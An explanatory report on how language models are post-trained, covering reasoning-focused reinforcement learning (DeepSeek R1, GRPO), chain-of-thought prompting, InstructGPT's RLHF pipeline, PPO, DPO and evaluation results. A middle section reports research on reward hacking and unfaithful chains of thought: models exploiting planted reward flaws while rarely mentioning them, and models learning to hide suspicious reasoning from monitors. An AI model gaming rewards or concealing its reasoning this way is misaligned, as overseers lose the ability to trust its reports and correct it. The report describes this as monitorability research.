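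*Scaling Instruction-Finetuned Language Models*, which came out a month before ChatGPT, describes how Google deliberately trained a model to reason in steps. Chung, Hou and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned PaLM on about 1,800 tasks phrased as instructions. Nine of their datasets included written-out reasoning, among them GSM8K's training set. Without those nine, the tuning made the resulting model, Flan-PaLM, worse at reasoning in steps than the original PaLM. Instruction tuning can evidently weaken step-by-step reasoning as well as strengthen it, depending on what the example answers look like. Wang and Zhou noticed that their instruction-tuned models still sometimes went straight to an answer, even with worked solutions in the training data.

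### Rewarding right answers

Flan-PaLM learned to imitate solutions that people had written, which are expensive to collect and may not show the best way for a model to reach an answer. Developers have since found a way to train models using only the final answers. In this method, called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model writes its own steps, a program checks the result, and training makes successful attempts more likely. In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), dates the company's first convincing results to mid-2023, so this kind of training cannot explain the ChatGPT released in November 2022.

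OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024 but gave few details about its training. About four months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1 and published its training method (Raschka, 2026, *Controlling Reasoning Effort in LLMs*). *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) is therefore the most detailed account of how such a model is trained.

DeepSeek first trained a model called R1-Zero, starting from a base model with 671 billion weights and skipping supervised fine-tuning. It used a short template to instruct the model to write its reasoning between one pair of tags and its answer between another. The reward had two equally weighted parts, neither of which depended on whether the reasoning was sound. One was for a correct answer, which a program could check by comparing a number with the known result or by running code on test cases. The other was for using the tags properly.

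For each question, the model wrote 16 attempts, and the training algorithm compared them with one another. Attempt i, with reward rᵢ, received the score

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the 16 rewards) / (standard deviation of the 16 rewards)

Suppose 4 of the 16 attempts are right and earn 1, the other 12 earn 0, and all 16 use the tags properly. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each right attempt scores about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training then makes every token in the right attempts somewhat more probable and every token in the wrong ones somewhat less probable. The algorithm, GRPO, is a simpler variant of the one OpenAI used for ChatGPT.

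R1-Zero's published accuracy on AIME 2024, a competition for strong American high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% over 10,400 training steps. (Some accounts, such as *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025), give the second figure as 71.0%.) Taking the most common answer among 16 attempts raised accuracy to 86.7%. The attempts also grew to hundreds or thousands of tokens during training, because longer attempts were right more often. R1-Zero increasingly checked its work and tried other approaches, though nobody had written examples of this for it. At one point in training, it suddenly began to use the word "wait" far more when going back over a step.

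R1-Zero was awkward to use. Its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. To make R1, DeepSeek started again from the base model with several stages of training:

1. Developers fine-tuned the base model on thousands of examples of readable, conversational reasoning.
2. They ran reinforcement learning on checkable answers, with an extra reward for keeping the reasoning in one language. This cost a little accuracy.
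3. They collected good outputs from the result and used them for another round of supervised fine-tuning, along with writing tasks and other material that needs no long reasoning.
4. They ran reinforcement learning again, now adding reward models for helpfulness and safety.

The last stage resembles the training behind ChatGPT, except that another DeepSeek model made the comparisons for the helpfulness reward. DeepSeek used those reward models only in the final 400 of the stage's 1,700 steps, because it found that training on them for longer led R1 to exploit their mistakes. For the same reason, it used no learned reward models for maths and coding. R1 scored 79.8% on AIME 2024, about level with o1's 79.2%.

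Developers now commonly fine-tune a model on long chains of thought, then train it with reinforcement learning on problems whose answers can be checked (*Monitorability as a Free Gift*, 2026).

### New ability, or easier access to an old one

Training might have raised R1-Zero's score by giving it new abilities or by making it use abilities the base model already had. Pachocki's description of OpenAI's own work, "unlocking the capability of pretrained models to form their own chains of thought", fits the second explanation better. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested the two explanations by giving models many attempts at each problem.

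Their measure is pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt, its chance of solving it at least once is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. A base model that solves a problem on only 2% of attempts would therefore have about a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 128 attempts. Pass@k shows whether a model can find a solution at all, but it is a poor guide to everyday performance because a user with one question doesn't know which of 128 answers to believe.

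The models trained by reinforcement learning beat their base models in every comparison when each had one attempt at a problem. The base models overtook them on maths, coding and problems with images when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On one set of science and maths problems, a base model with 32 billion weights was about 9 points ahead at 128 attempts. In a separate training run, single-attempt accuracy on the training questions rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved at least once in 256 attempts fell. Training had made the model favour approaches that usually worked and abandon some that rarely did.

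Lucky guesses could inflate the base models' scores, because a wrong chain of thought can still end in the right number. Yue and colleagues therefore read the solutions to the hardest GSM8K problems each model had solved. At least one chain of thought was correct for 24 of the base model's 25 problems and for 23 of the trained model's 25. They also found that the base model assigned high probability to the trained model's solutions. They concluded that reinforcement learning, as developers then practised it, made existing reasoning more frequent but added no new reasoning. Fine-tuning a small model on R1's written reasoning, by contrast, let it solve problems it had never solved before.

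GRPO's formula gives a reason to expect this. If all 16 attempts at a question are wrong, each attempt's reward equals the mean, so the correctness reward produces no training signal. The model can learn directly only from questions it already solves sometimes.

Several replies found cases that exceed the limit. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) used an artificial family of programming puzzles that a small instruction-tuned Qwen model never fully solved in 128 attempts. After reinforcement learning in stages, it solved all of them. *Does RLVR Extend Reasoning Boundaries?* (2025) trained an image-reading model to navigate mazes. The base model failed every maze of five or more steps even with 512 attempts, and training extended its range from two steps to about six. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) proposes that the model first gets better at small sub-tasks it can already do and can then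 chain them into solutions the base model never produced, which would get around the missing reward signal.

These results contradict Yue and colleagues less than the titles suggest. The replies mostly used narrow puzzles that the base model never solved, while Yue and colleagues used standard tests on which it had some success. Length of training may matter too. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) argues that early training narrows the range of problems a model can solve and that prolonged training widens it, and Yue and colleagues had left open whether more training would change their result. The evidence best supports the view that most early gains come from making existing reasoning reliable, while new combinations of skills come with longer or better-designed training. Either way, going from 15.6% to 77.9% is a very large improvement for a user who asks once.

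### What the prompt still adds

Telling a model to write out its steps changes little once it does so by default. In *The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) tested eight models on 198 graduate-level science questions, asking each question 25 times per condition. They compared the prompt "Think step by step" with an instruction to answer directly, without explanation.

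Average accuracy rose in all five models without built-in reasoning. The smallest gain was 4.4%, for GPT-4o-mini, which was too small to rule out chance, and the largest was 13.5%, for Gemini 2.0 Flash. Among the three reasoning models, accuracy rose by 2.9% and 3.1% in two and fell by 3.3% in the third. The reasoning models also took 20 to 80% longer to respond, usually an extra 10 to 20 seconds.

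Even the larger gains overstate how much the phrase helps in ordinary use. The comparison was with a prompt that, like Chen and colleagues' immediate-answer condition, prevented the model from writing steps, and ordinary users don't write such prompts. When Meincke and colleagues let the models reply as they normally would, many reasoned in steps anyway. They therefore advise against asking for only the answer to hard questions.

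Repeating each question 25 times also showed that Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 17.2% fewer questions correctly on all 25 attempts when told to think step by step. Longer answers vary more from one attempt to the next, so a model can become better on average and still start making occasional mistakes on questions it had always got right.

*Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve* attributes the change to developers now tuning models on datasets rich in step-by-step examples. Users can also now adjust how much a model reasons. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models, released in July 2026, each have five or six levels of reasoning effort, according to Raschka. A user who wants more steps can choose a higher level instead of adding "Let's think step by step" to the prompt, as users did with GPT-3.

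### Whether the steps show how the model reached its answer

Long chains of thought look like a record of the model's reasoning, and developers now read them as one. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) argues that systems that "think" in human language give overseers a rare chance to spot an intention to misbehave, though this kind of monitoring is imperfect and may be fragile. Monitoring depends on faithfulness, meaning how far the written steps reflect what produced the answer.

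The written steps are not guaranteed to be faithful to how the model reaches its answer. *Mitigating Query Shortcuts in Chain-of-Thought with Context-Aware Decoding* (2026) points out that the model can answer directly from the question, whatever the steps say, because the question stays in the input alongside them. Sometimes a model makes a mistake in its written steps but still gives the right answer because it corrected the error without writing the correction down.

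Turpin, Michael and colleagues showed in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023) that the steps a model writes can misrepresent why it chose its answer. They gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 multiple-choice questions after a few worked examples in which the right answer was always (A). The models then chose (A) more often on new questions and gave plausible reasoning that almost never mentioned the pattern. Across 13 tasks, this and similar nudges lowered accuracy by as much as 36%.

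Anthropic ran a similar test on reasoning models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). Its researchers asked each multiple-choice question with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured a certain answer. When the hint changed the model's answer to the suggested one, they checked whether the chain of thought mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Further reinforcement learning on checkable answers raised the rate at first, but it levelled off at 28% on one set of questions and 20% on another.

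They also trained models in settings with a planted flaw that rewarded wrong answers. The models learned to exploit the flaw on more than 99% of questions, but in most settings they mentioned it less than 2% of the time. *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) cites related work in which training a model to avoid suspicious-looking reasoning taught it to hide such behaviour instead.

These findings are compatible with the earlier evidence that reasoning steps help. LaMDA benefited only when its reasoning came before the answer, so the steps contributed to the answer. A chain of thought can include calculations that the model needs and still leave out another influence on its answer. Hints are especially easy to leave out because a model can pick one up in a single pass through its layers. A long calculation is much harder to do without writing out the steps, so monitoring might reveal more in tasks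 that require one.

That expectation is only partly right. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) tested four open models on problems they couldn't answer without steps, and still found influences that the steps didn't reveal. However, *Monitoring Monitorability* found that monitors with access to the chain of thought caught more misbehaviour than monitors that saw only a model's actions, and that longer chains were generally more revealing.

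OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examined how two abilities change as models improve. Both could make a model's reasoning harder to monitor. One is solving problems without written steps, which leaves less for a monitor to read. The other is controlling what the steps contain, which could let a model leave out incriminating thoughts.

The first ability grew as base models got better at predicting text, and some changes to network design increased it further. The second could grow with reinforcement learning and with training on text that other models had written. This second result complicates OpenAI's more reassuring report from March 2026 that models were surprisingly bad at controlling their chains of thought and got worse at it with more training after the base stage. OpenAI calls both abilities imperfect stand-ins for monitorability,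 but it expects chains of thought to become less useful for monitoring as models become more intelligent. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) likewise found, in pre-release tests of models, that several properties that make monitoring possible are weakening.

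## How reinforcement learning from human feedback trains a model

RLHF turns people's choices between responses into a reward for training. Unlike training on checkable answers, it doesn't need a program that can recognise a correct one. For example, no program can reliably tell whether an explanation of the moon landing suits a six-year-old, but most adults can read two explanations and pick the better one.

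OpenAI's version of the method grew out of work on simulated robots and video games. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) wanted a hopping robot to do backflips, but it is hard to write a formula that rewards a good backflip. They watched pairs of clips, each a second or two long, and chose the one they preferred. A separate network learned to predict their choices, and the robot practised using those predictions as its reward. It learned to flip over and land upright from 900 choices, in under an hour. The network makes the method practical because a person has to judge less than 1% of what the robot does.

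By 2019 researchers were using the method on language models. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained GPT-style models on about 65,000 comparisons between summaries, mostly of Reddit posts. Their procedure was close to the one later used for ChatGPT. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) applied it to many kinds of requests to produce InstructGPT. Their paper gives the sizes and settings that the ChatGPT announcement leaves out.

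### The labellers and the prompts

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through the freelancing site Upwork and the labelling company Scale AI, choosing people who did well on a screening test. These labellers wrote example answers and ranked answers from models.

OpenAI also needed realistic requests, but GPT-3's customers seldom typed plain instructions, so labellers wrote the first prompts. For some, they made up any task they could think of. For others, they wrote an instruction with several worked examples, or a task based on what customers had said they wanted to use the models for. OpenAI trained an early InstructGPT on labellers' answers alone and released it for testing in January 2021. It then collected the requests people sent to this model through the Playground, a web page for trying out OpenAI's models. It removed near-duplicates, kept at most about 200 prompts per user and filtered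 personal details out of the training data.

The data was over 96% English. In about 46% of the prompts, customers asked the model to write something, such as a story or an advertisement. Another 12% were general questions, 11% were requests for ideas, and only 8% were chat.

Each step had its own set of training prompts:

| Step | Prompts from labellers | Prompts from customers | Total | What labellers added |
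|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Supervised fine-tuning | 11,295 | 1,430 | 12,725 | A written answer to each |
| 2. Reward model | 6,623 | 26,584 | 33,207 | A ranking of 4 to 9 answers to each |
| 3. Reinforcement learning | 0 | 31,144 | 31,144 | Nothing |

Labellers wrote fewer instructions than the number of labeller prompts counted in step 1. When a labeller supplied an instruction with several examples, OpenAI made several prompts from it, each with different examples.

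### Step one: imitating written answers

Supervised fine-tuning trains GPT-3 further on the labellers' written answers. For the moon landing request, a labeller might write three simple sentences about astronauts and a rocket. The model still learns to predict the next token, but from these texts instead of web pages.

The answers were short, averaging 38 tokens for the labellers' own prompts and 88 for the customers' prompts. Ouyang and colleagues trained the model on the whole set 16 times. After one pass, the model was already overfitting, meaning that further training made it worse at predicting written answers it had not seen. The researchers continued because labellers preferred the outputs of models trained for longer, and they used the reward model from step two to choose the final version.

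This step produces a model that usually answers a request instead of continuing it, but training by imitation has drawbacks. Stiennon and colleagues point out that it doesn't distinguish important errors, such as an invented fact, from trivial ones, such as choosing a different synonym from the labeller's. It also pushes the model to copy the weaker examples along with the good ones. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* notes that imitation gives the model a particular response to copy, whereas comparisons also show it what to avoid.

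### Step two: predicting which answer labellers prefer

To train the reward model, OpenAI collected four to nine answers to each prompt, mostly from models that had been through supervised fine-tuning. A labeller rated each answer from 1 to 7, then ranked the answers from best to worst, with ties allowed. OpenAI instructed labellers to put helpfulness to the user ahead of truthfulness and harmlessness when labelling this training data.

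Rankings have an advantage over ratings because people are more consistent when comparing than when scoring, as Christiano and colleagues had found. Two people who prefer the same answer may still score it differently, one giving it a 5 and the other a 6.

The reward model is itself a GPT-3 model, with its last layer replaced. The original layer gives a probability for every possible next token, while the new one gives a single number r(x, y), the score of answer y to prompt x. Training uses a standard formula, the Bradley–Terry model, to turn two scores into the probability that a labeller prefers one answer to the other:

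P(labeller prefers A to B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Chess ratings work in a similar way, since the gap between two players' ratings predicts how likely one is to beat the other. Writing "preferred" and "rejected" for the two answers in a pair, the loss that training tries to reduce is

loss = average over all pairs of [ −log σ(r(x, preferred) − r(x, rejected)) ]

Suppose the reward model gives 1.2 to a clear explanation of the moon landing and 0.2 to one full of technical terms. The gap is 1, so the predicted probability that the labeller prefers the clear explanation is σ(1) = 0.73. If the labeller does prefer it, the loss is −log 0.73 = 0.31, using natural logarithms. If the labeller prefers the technical one, the loss is −log 0.27 = 1.31. Training changes the reward model's weights to widen the gap when the prediction was right and to narrow or reverse it when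 the prediction was wrong. The correction is larger when the model gave more probability to the explanation the labeller rejected.

A ranking of K answers contains K(K − 1)/2 pairs, which is 6 pairs for four answers and 36 for nine. The 33,207 prompts therefore yielded roughly 200,000 to 1.2 million pairs, before OpenAI dropped the ties. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled all the pairs together, the reward model overfitted in a single pass over the data because the same answer appeared in several pairs. They solved this by training on all the pairs from a prompt together, which also saved computation because the model had to process each answer only once.

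The loss depends only on the differences between scores, so adding 10 to every score would not change it. OpenAI shifted the scores so that the answers written by labellers averaged 0. A positive score therefore means that an answer scored higher than the labellers' answers did on average.

OpenAI used a reward model with 6 billion weights for every size of InstructGPT, including the largest, which had 175 billion. A larger reward model could predict labellers' choices somewhat better, but its training was less stable and it made the next step require much more computation. In a test, reward models correctly predicted 72.4% of the choices made by labellers whose rankings they had trained on. That is probably close to the best possible, because two labellers agreed only 72.6% of the time.

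### Step three: training against the reward model

Reinforcement learning needs no further work from labellers. The program takes one of the customers' prompts, the policy (the language model in training) writes an answer, and the reward model scores it. Training then makes high-scoring answers more probable and low-scoring ones less probable. The episode ends after one answer, so the policy never handles a follow-up question.

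The policy does not simply chase the highest score. Its full objective has three parts:

objective = average of [ r(x, y) − β · log( p(y | x) / p₀(y | x) ) ] + γ · average of [ log p(w) ]

Here p is the policy and p₀ is a frozen copy of the model from before this step. In the first average, x is a customer's prompt and y is the policy's answer to it. In the second, w is a passage from GPT-3's original training text. InstructGPT's settings were β = 0.02 and γ = 27.8.

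**The reward,** r(x, y), is the reward model's score for the whole answer.

**The KL penalty**, the term with β, lowers the reward for answers that the policy now gives much more probability than the frozen copy did. The penalty adds up over tokens. If an answer has 50 tokens and the policy has made each twice as probable, the logarithm of the probability ratio is 50 × 0.693 = 34.7, and multiplying by β gives a penalty of 0.02 × 34.7 = 0.69. Averaged over the policy's own answers, this logarithm is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. Stiennon and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. It discourages the policy from collapsing onto a single way of answering, and it keeps answers similar to those the reward model was trained on, because that model's scores may mean little for very different text.

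**The pretraining term**, the part with γ, rewards the policy for still predicting ordinary text well. Ouyang and colleagues added it because reinforcement learning without it lowered the model's scores on some public language tests, a drop they call an alignment tax. They used eight passages of ordinary text for every answer the policy wrote.

Ouyang and colleagues trained a separate model to serve as both the starting policy and the frozen copy, instead of using the model that step one produced after 16 passes. They trained this separate model with only two passes over the written answers and mixed in 10% ordinary text. The policy then wrote 256,000 answers in 500 batches of 512, or about eight answers per prompt.

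### How PPO changes the weights

In supervised fine-tuning, a program can calculate directly how a small change in each weight would affect the loss. It cannot do this for the reward, because the policy picks each token by a random draw and the score depends on which tokens are drawn. PPO instead samples answers from the policy, checks whether each scored better or worse than expected, and adjusts the probabilities of that answer's tokens accordingly.

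The expectation comes from another network, the value model, which predicts the score that an answer will get from the text so far. InstructGPT's value model had 6 billion weights and started as a copy of the reward model. The difference between how things turned out and how the value model expected them to turn out is the advantage, A. (DeepSeek's GRPO does without a value model.)

A batch of answers is costly to produce, so it is tempting to make a large change to the weights on the strength of each one. But the advantages describe answers that the old policy wrote, and they become unreliable once the policy has changed a lot. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, dealt with this by limiting how much the policy can gain from changing a token's probability. Let ρ be the token's probability under the current policy divided by its probability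 under the policy that wrote the batch. For each token, PPO maximises

min( ρ · A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A )

The clip function replaces any ρ below 1 − ε with 1 − ε and any ρ above 1 + ε with 1 + ε. InstructGPT used ε = 0.2, so the limits were 0.8 and 1.2.

Take a token that had a probability of 0.10 when the policy wrote the batch:

- If its advantage is +2, raising the probability to 0.12 makes ρ = 1.2 and the objective 2.4. Raising it further to 0.15 makes ρ · A = 3, but the clipped value is still 2.4 and the formula takes the smaller number. The policy gains nothing from going past 0.12.
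- If its advantage is −2, lowering the probability to 0.08 improves the objective from −2 to −1.6. Lowering it further gains nothing.
- If its advantage is −2 but the probability has risen to 0.15, perhaps as a side effect of changes to other tokens, ρ · A = −3 and the clipped value is −2.4. The formula again takes the smaller number, −3, so the policy still has the full incentive to undo the mistake.

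Schulman and colleagues compared versions of PPO on seven simulated robot tasks, scoring them on a scale where a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1. PPO averaged 0.82 with the clip set at ε = 0.2. Without any limit on updates it averaged −0.39, mainly because it scored far below 0 on one task. *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) describes the clip as an approximation to an older method that strictly limited each update but took more computation.

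The clip limits how fast the policy changes by comparing it with itself at the start of the current batch. The policy could still drift a long way over 500 batches, and the KL penalty limits that drift by comparing the policy with the frozen copy throughout training.

### Why this mostly reweights what the model already does

Leaving out the pretraining term, it is possible to work out exactly which policy would be best. For a given prompt, the objective is

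J(p) = Σ p(y) · r(y) − β · Σ p(y) · log( p(y) / p₀(y) )

where the sums run over all possible answers y. Now define a new distribution by multiplying each answer's starting probability by exp(r/β):

p\*(y) = p₀(y) · exp( r(y)/β ) / Z

Z is the sum of p₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β) over all answers, and dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

r(y) = β · log( p\*(y) / p₀(y) ) + β · log Z

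Putting this expression for r(y) into the objective, the terms with p₀ cancel and leave

J(p) = β · log Z − β · Σ p(y) · log( p(y) / p\*(y) )

The first term does not depend on the policy. The sum in the second term is the KL divergence between p and p\*, which is never negative and is zero only when p equals p\*. The best policy is therefore p\*. The result is well known, and *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives the same proof. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets it as an update of beliefs, in which the starting model is the prior and the reward is the evidence.

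In a simplified version of the moon landing request, suppose the starting model continues the text with more assignments 70% of the time, which earns a reward of 0, and answers the request 30% of the time, which earns a reward of 2. With β = 1, the continuation's weight stays at 0.7 × e⁰ = 0.7, while the answer's weight becomes 0.3 × e² = 2.22. The answer's new probability is 2.22 / (0.7 + 2.22) = 0.76. A smaller penalty lets the same reward move the model further. With β = 0.5, the answer's weight becomes 0.3 × e⁴ = 16.4 and its probability rises to 0.96.

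In both cases the model could already produce the answer, and training made it do so more often. Because the formula only multiplies the starting probabilities, an answer with a starting probability of zero would stay at zero, and two answers with equal rewards keep their original ratio. Language models never give a text a probability of exactly zero, but the limit still applies in practice because the policy learns only from answers it has written. An excellent explanation that the starting model would produce once in a billion attempts is very unlikely to appear among 256,000.

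OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), the blog post that introduced InstructGPT, similarly says that the training "unlocks" capabilities that GPT-3 already had but that were hard to bring out with prompts. It argues this from the training's small scale, which was less than 2% of the computing and data used in pretraining. Ouyang and colleagues give the computing in petaflop/s-days, where one is a full day of computing at 10¹⁵ operations per second. GPT-3's pretraining took 3,640, supervised fine-tuning of the largest model took 4.9, and reinforcement learning took 60.

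However, the derivation describes the best possible policy, which real training may never reach. With InstructGPT's β of 0.02, a reward gap of 2 would multiply the odds of the higher-scoring answer by e¹⁰⁰, so the ideal policy would almost always write the answers the reward model scores highest. The 500 batches of training presumably stopped well short of that. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) observes that, in practice, an explicit KL penalty often makes little difference compared with stopping training once the policy has moved a certain distance.

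The formula also starts from a model that had already been through supervised fine-tuning, which can introduce behaviour that GPT-3 rarely showed. The policy changes as it trains, so an answer that was once too rare to appear can become common enough to earn a reward after training has made its parts more likely. The maze and puzzle experiments suggest something similar for reasoning models. So "reweighting" describes a short, light run of RLHF like InstructGPT's well, but it does not describe everything that reinforcement learning can do.

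### What OpenAI changed for ChatGPT

InstructGPT learned to answer single requests, while ChatGPT had to hold a conversation. OpenAI kept the three steps and changed the data.

For supervised fine-tuning, trainers wrote conversations in which they played both the user and the assistant. They could see model-written suggestions while composing their replies. This presumably made the work faster and may also have kept the examples close to what the model could already write. OpenAI mixed these conversations with the InstructGPT data, which it had converted into dialogue. A request and its answer would become a user's message and the assistant's reply.

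To collect data for the reward model, OpenAI had trainers chat with the bot. It then picked one of the bot's messages at random, had the model write several alternatives, and asked trainers to rank them. The rankings could reflect how well a reply fitted the conversation up to that point. For example, trainers could consider whether a shorter version of the moon landing story was still suitable for a six-year-old.

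OpenAI ran several rounds of this process. In the procedure Ouyang and colleagues had described, labellers compare answers from the latest policy, a new reward model learns from those comparisons, and a new policy trains against that reward model. For InstructGPT, most comparisons still came from supervised models, and only some came from policies trained by PPO. Fresh comparisons matter because a policy can learn to write kinds of answers that were absent from the reward model's training data. Christiano and colleagues saw this happen in the video game Pong. When they collected all the human choices at the start, the program sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and it repeated the same rally endlessly.

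In the launch post, OpenAI doesn't say how many trainers or conversations it used, how many rounds it ran or what its settings were, so InstructGPT's numbers are only a rough guide to ChatGPT's.

### How developers do it now

The three-step process is complicated to run because, during PPO, the developer has to run the policy, the frozen copy, the reward model and the value model together while the policy generates text. Most of the changes since 2022 simplify the process, replace human labour or use a more reliable reward.

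Direct preference optimization (DPO) removes both the reward model and the reinforcement learning. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from the rearranged formula above, which expresses an answer's reward through the policy's own probabilities. The troublesome part is Z, which nobody can compute because it sums over every possible answer. But the reward model's loss uses only the gap between two scores for the same prompt, and Z cancels out of the gap. This leaves a loss that needs only the policy and the frozen copy:

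loss = −log σ( β · log[ p(preferred) / p₀(preferred) ] − β · log[ p(rejected) / p₀(rejected) ] )

Suppose β = 1 and the policy has doubled the preferred answer's probability and halved the rejected one's. The gap is log 2 − log 0.5 = 1.39, which gives a predicted preference of 0.80 and a loss of 0.22. Before training, when the policy and the frozen copy were identical, the prediction was 0.50 and the loss was 0.69. The developer can reduce this loss by ordinary training on a fixed set of comparisons, without generating any text from the policy.

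In tests on models with up to 6 billion weights, Rafailov and colleagues found that DPO did at least as well as PPO at controlling sentiment, summarising and answering single requests. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) also describes it as simpler to implement and more stable. DPO took a few months to catch on. According to Nathan Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (updated September 2026), the first influential DPO models appeared in late 2023, after developers found that DPO needed smaller adjustments to the weights at each step. Variants of it then dominated openly published work through 2024. Lambert still judges that methods using actual reinforcement learning "continue to win out" despite the extra trouble, but he admits that their advantage is hard to quantify, so his judgment is more an experienced developer's opinion than a measured result.

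AI feedback replaces some of the human labelling. A developer writes down what makes a good answer, and a model that already follows instructions uses those criteria to compare pairs of answers, so people no longer judge every pair. Anthropic's Constitutional AI is the best-known example. Cost is a strong reason to use AI feedback, since Lambert puts budgets for human data at roughly $100,000 to $1 million, more than most open projects can afford.

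Developers usually add training on checkable answers to preference training instead of choosing between the two. Tülu 3, which the Allen Institute for AI published with its full recipe in 2024, combines them like this:

| | InstructGPT (2022) | Tülu 3 (2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Example answers | About 13,000, mainly written by people | About 1 million, mainly written by other models |
| Preferences | Rankings of answers to 33,000 prompts | About 1 million pairs of answers |
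| Reinforcement learning | 31,000 prompts, scored by a reward model | About 10,000 prompts with checkable answers |

The most advanced models now go through many more rounds than this. Some developers train several specialised models and merge their weights into one model. In Lambert's account, preference training still serves a distinct purpose in shaping style and other qualities that people can recognise but find hard to define.

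Training after the base stage is also taking a larger share of computing. Lambert long favoured the view that this training mainly draws out what a base model can already do, and he compares it to a Formula 1 team improving a car over a season without changing its chassis. He now expects this to hold only for lighter training. DeepSeek used about 147,000 GPU-hours on reinforcement learning for R1, about 5% of the 2.8 million used to pretrain its base model. By 2026, a single experiment on how to scale up reinforcement learning could take 10,000 to 100,000 GPU-hours.

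## What human feedback changed in the model's behaviour

A high reward score shows that the policy has learned to score well on the reward model, which only approximates human preferences. To measure those preferences directly, Ouyang and colleagues had labellers compare answers to new prompts from customers whose requests were not used in training. Labellers were told to prioritise truthfulness and harmlessness in these tests, rather than helpfulness as in training.

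The comparisons covered the base GPT-3 model, GPT-3 after supervised fine-tuning (SFT), and GPT-3 after PPO. Some of the PPO models had the pretraining term in their objective, and the name InstructGPT refers only to those. The gap between the SFT and PPO models is only a rough measure of what PPO added, because PPO started from a separately trained supervised model.

### Which answers labellers preferred

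The table shows how often labellers preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answer to one from another model with 175 billion weights. The margins are 95% confidence intervals.

| InstructGPT compared with | Labellers preferred InstructGPT |
|---|---|
| GPT-3, given only the customer's prompt | 85 ± 3% |
| GPT-3, with a few-shot prompt added | 71 ± 4% |
| GPT-3 after SFT on labellers' answers | 73.4 ± 2% |
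| GPT-3 tuned on the FLAN data | 78 ± 4% |
| GPT-3 tuned on the T0 data | 79 ± 4% |

The third row is the best measure of what reinforcement learning added, since both models had already been trained on labellers' written answers. SFT also made a large difference. When Ouyang and colleagues compared every model with the SFT model, plain GPT-3 did worst, followed by GPT-3 with the few-shot prompt, then SFT, then PPO. Adding the pretraining term hardly changed labellers' preferences.

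Two of the researchers competed to write the few-shot prompt, each spending an hour looking for text that would make GPT-3 follow instructions. The winning prompt cut InstructGPT's advantage from odds of nearly 6 to 1 to about 2.4 to 1. Anyone willing to work on a prompt could therefore have closed much of the gap between GPT-3 and InstructGPT, though most users would not have known how.

The best-known result is that labellers preferred the smallest InstructGPT, with 1.3 billion weights, to the 175-billion-weight GPT-3. They did so despite the small model's lower score on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the sensible continuation of a passage. With worked examples in the prompt, it scored 55.9%, against 79.1% for the large GPT-3. Customers mostly wanted their requests carried out, and a small model trained to do that can be more useful to them than a large one that strays from the request.

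These prompts might have favoured InstructGPT, because customers had written them for earlier InstructGPT models. Ouyang and colleagues repeated the comparison on prompts that customers had sent to GPT-3, and the results were much the same.

The FLAN and T0 rows test whether any instruction tuning would have done as well. Both are collections of academic language datasets rephrased as instructions, and Ouyang and colleagues trained a separate GPT-3 model on about a million examples from each. These models did about as well as GPT-3 with the few-shot prompt and worse than the SFT model, which had learned from only about 13,000 examples. This is probably because academic datasets favour tasks that a program can mark, such as classification and question answering, which made up only about 18% of customers' requests. Most requests were for open-ended writing or ideas. The comparison also favoured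 InstructGPT, because its training prompts came from the same source as the test prompts.

### Following instructions and inventing facts

Labellers also answered yes-or-no questions about each response. They found that InstructGPT was more likely than GPT-3 to attempt the right task and to obey explicit constraints, such as a limit of two paragraphs. It still struggled when a request contained several constraints.

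On tasks where the answer should use only information in the prompt, such as summarising a document, InstructGPT invented facts 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. This reduction did not come from PPO, because the SFT models invented facts less often than the PPO models in the InstructGPT paper's chart.

Some of the improvement carried over to requests that were rare in training. When asked in French for a short story about a frog who travels to ancient Greece, GPT-3 produced three more story assignments. InstructGPT wrote the story in French, although almost all of its training data was in English. It was less reliable in Swedish, and wrote most of the same story in English. Ouyang and colleagues picked these prompts as illustrations and didn't measure how often InstructGPT succeeded.

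### Truthfulness, toxicity and bias

Ouyang and colleagues also ran automatic tests. These are the results for the models with 175 billion weights:

| Test | GPT-3 | SFT | PPO | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA: true answers | 28.4% | 51.5% | 75.5% | 71.2% |
| TruthfulQA: true and informative answers | 25.1% | 27.1% | 75.2% | 68.9% |
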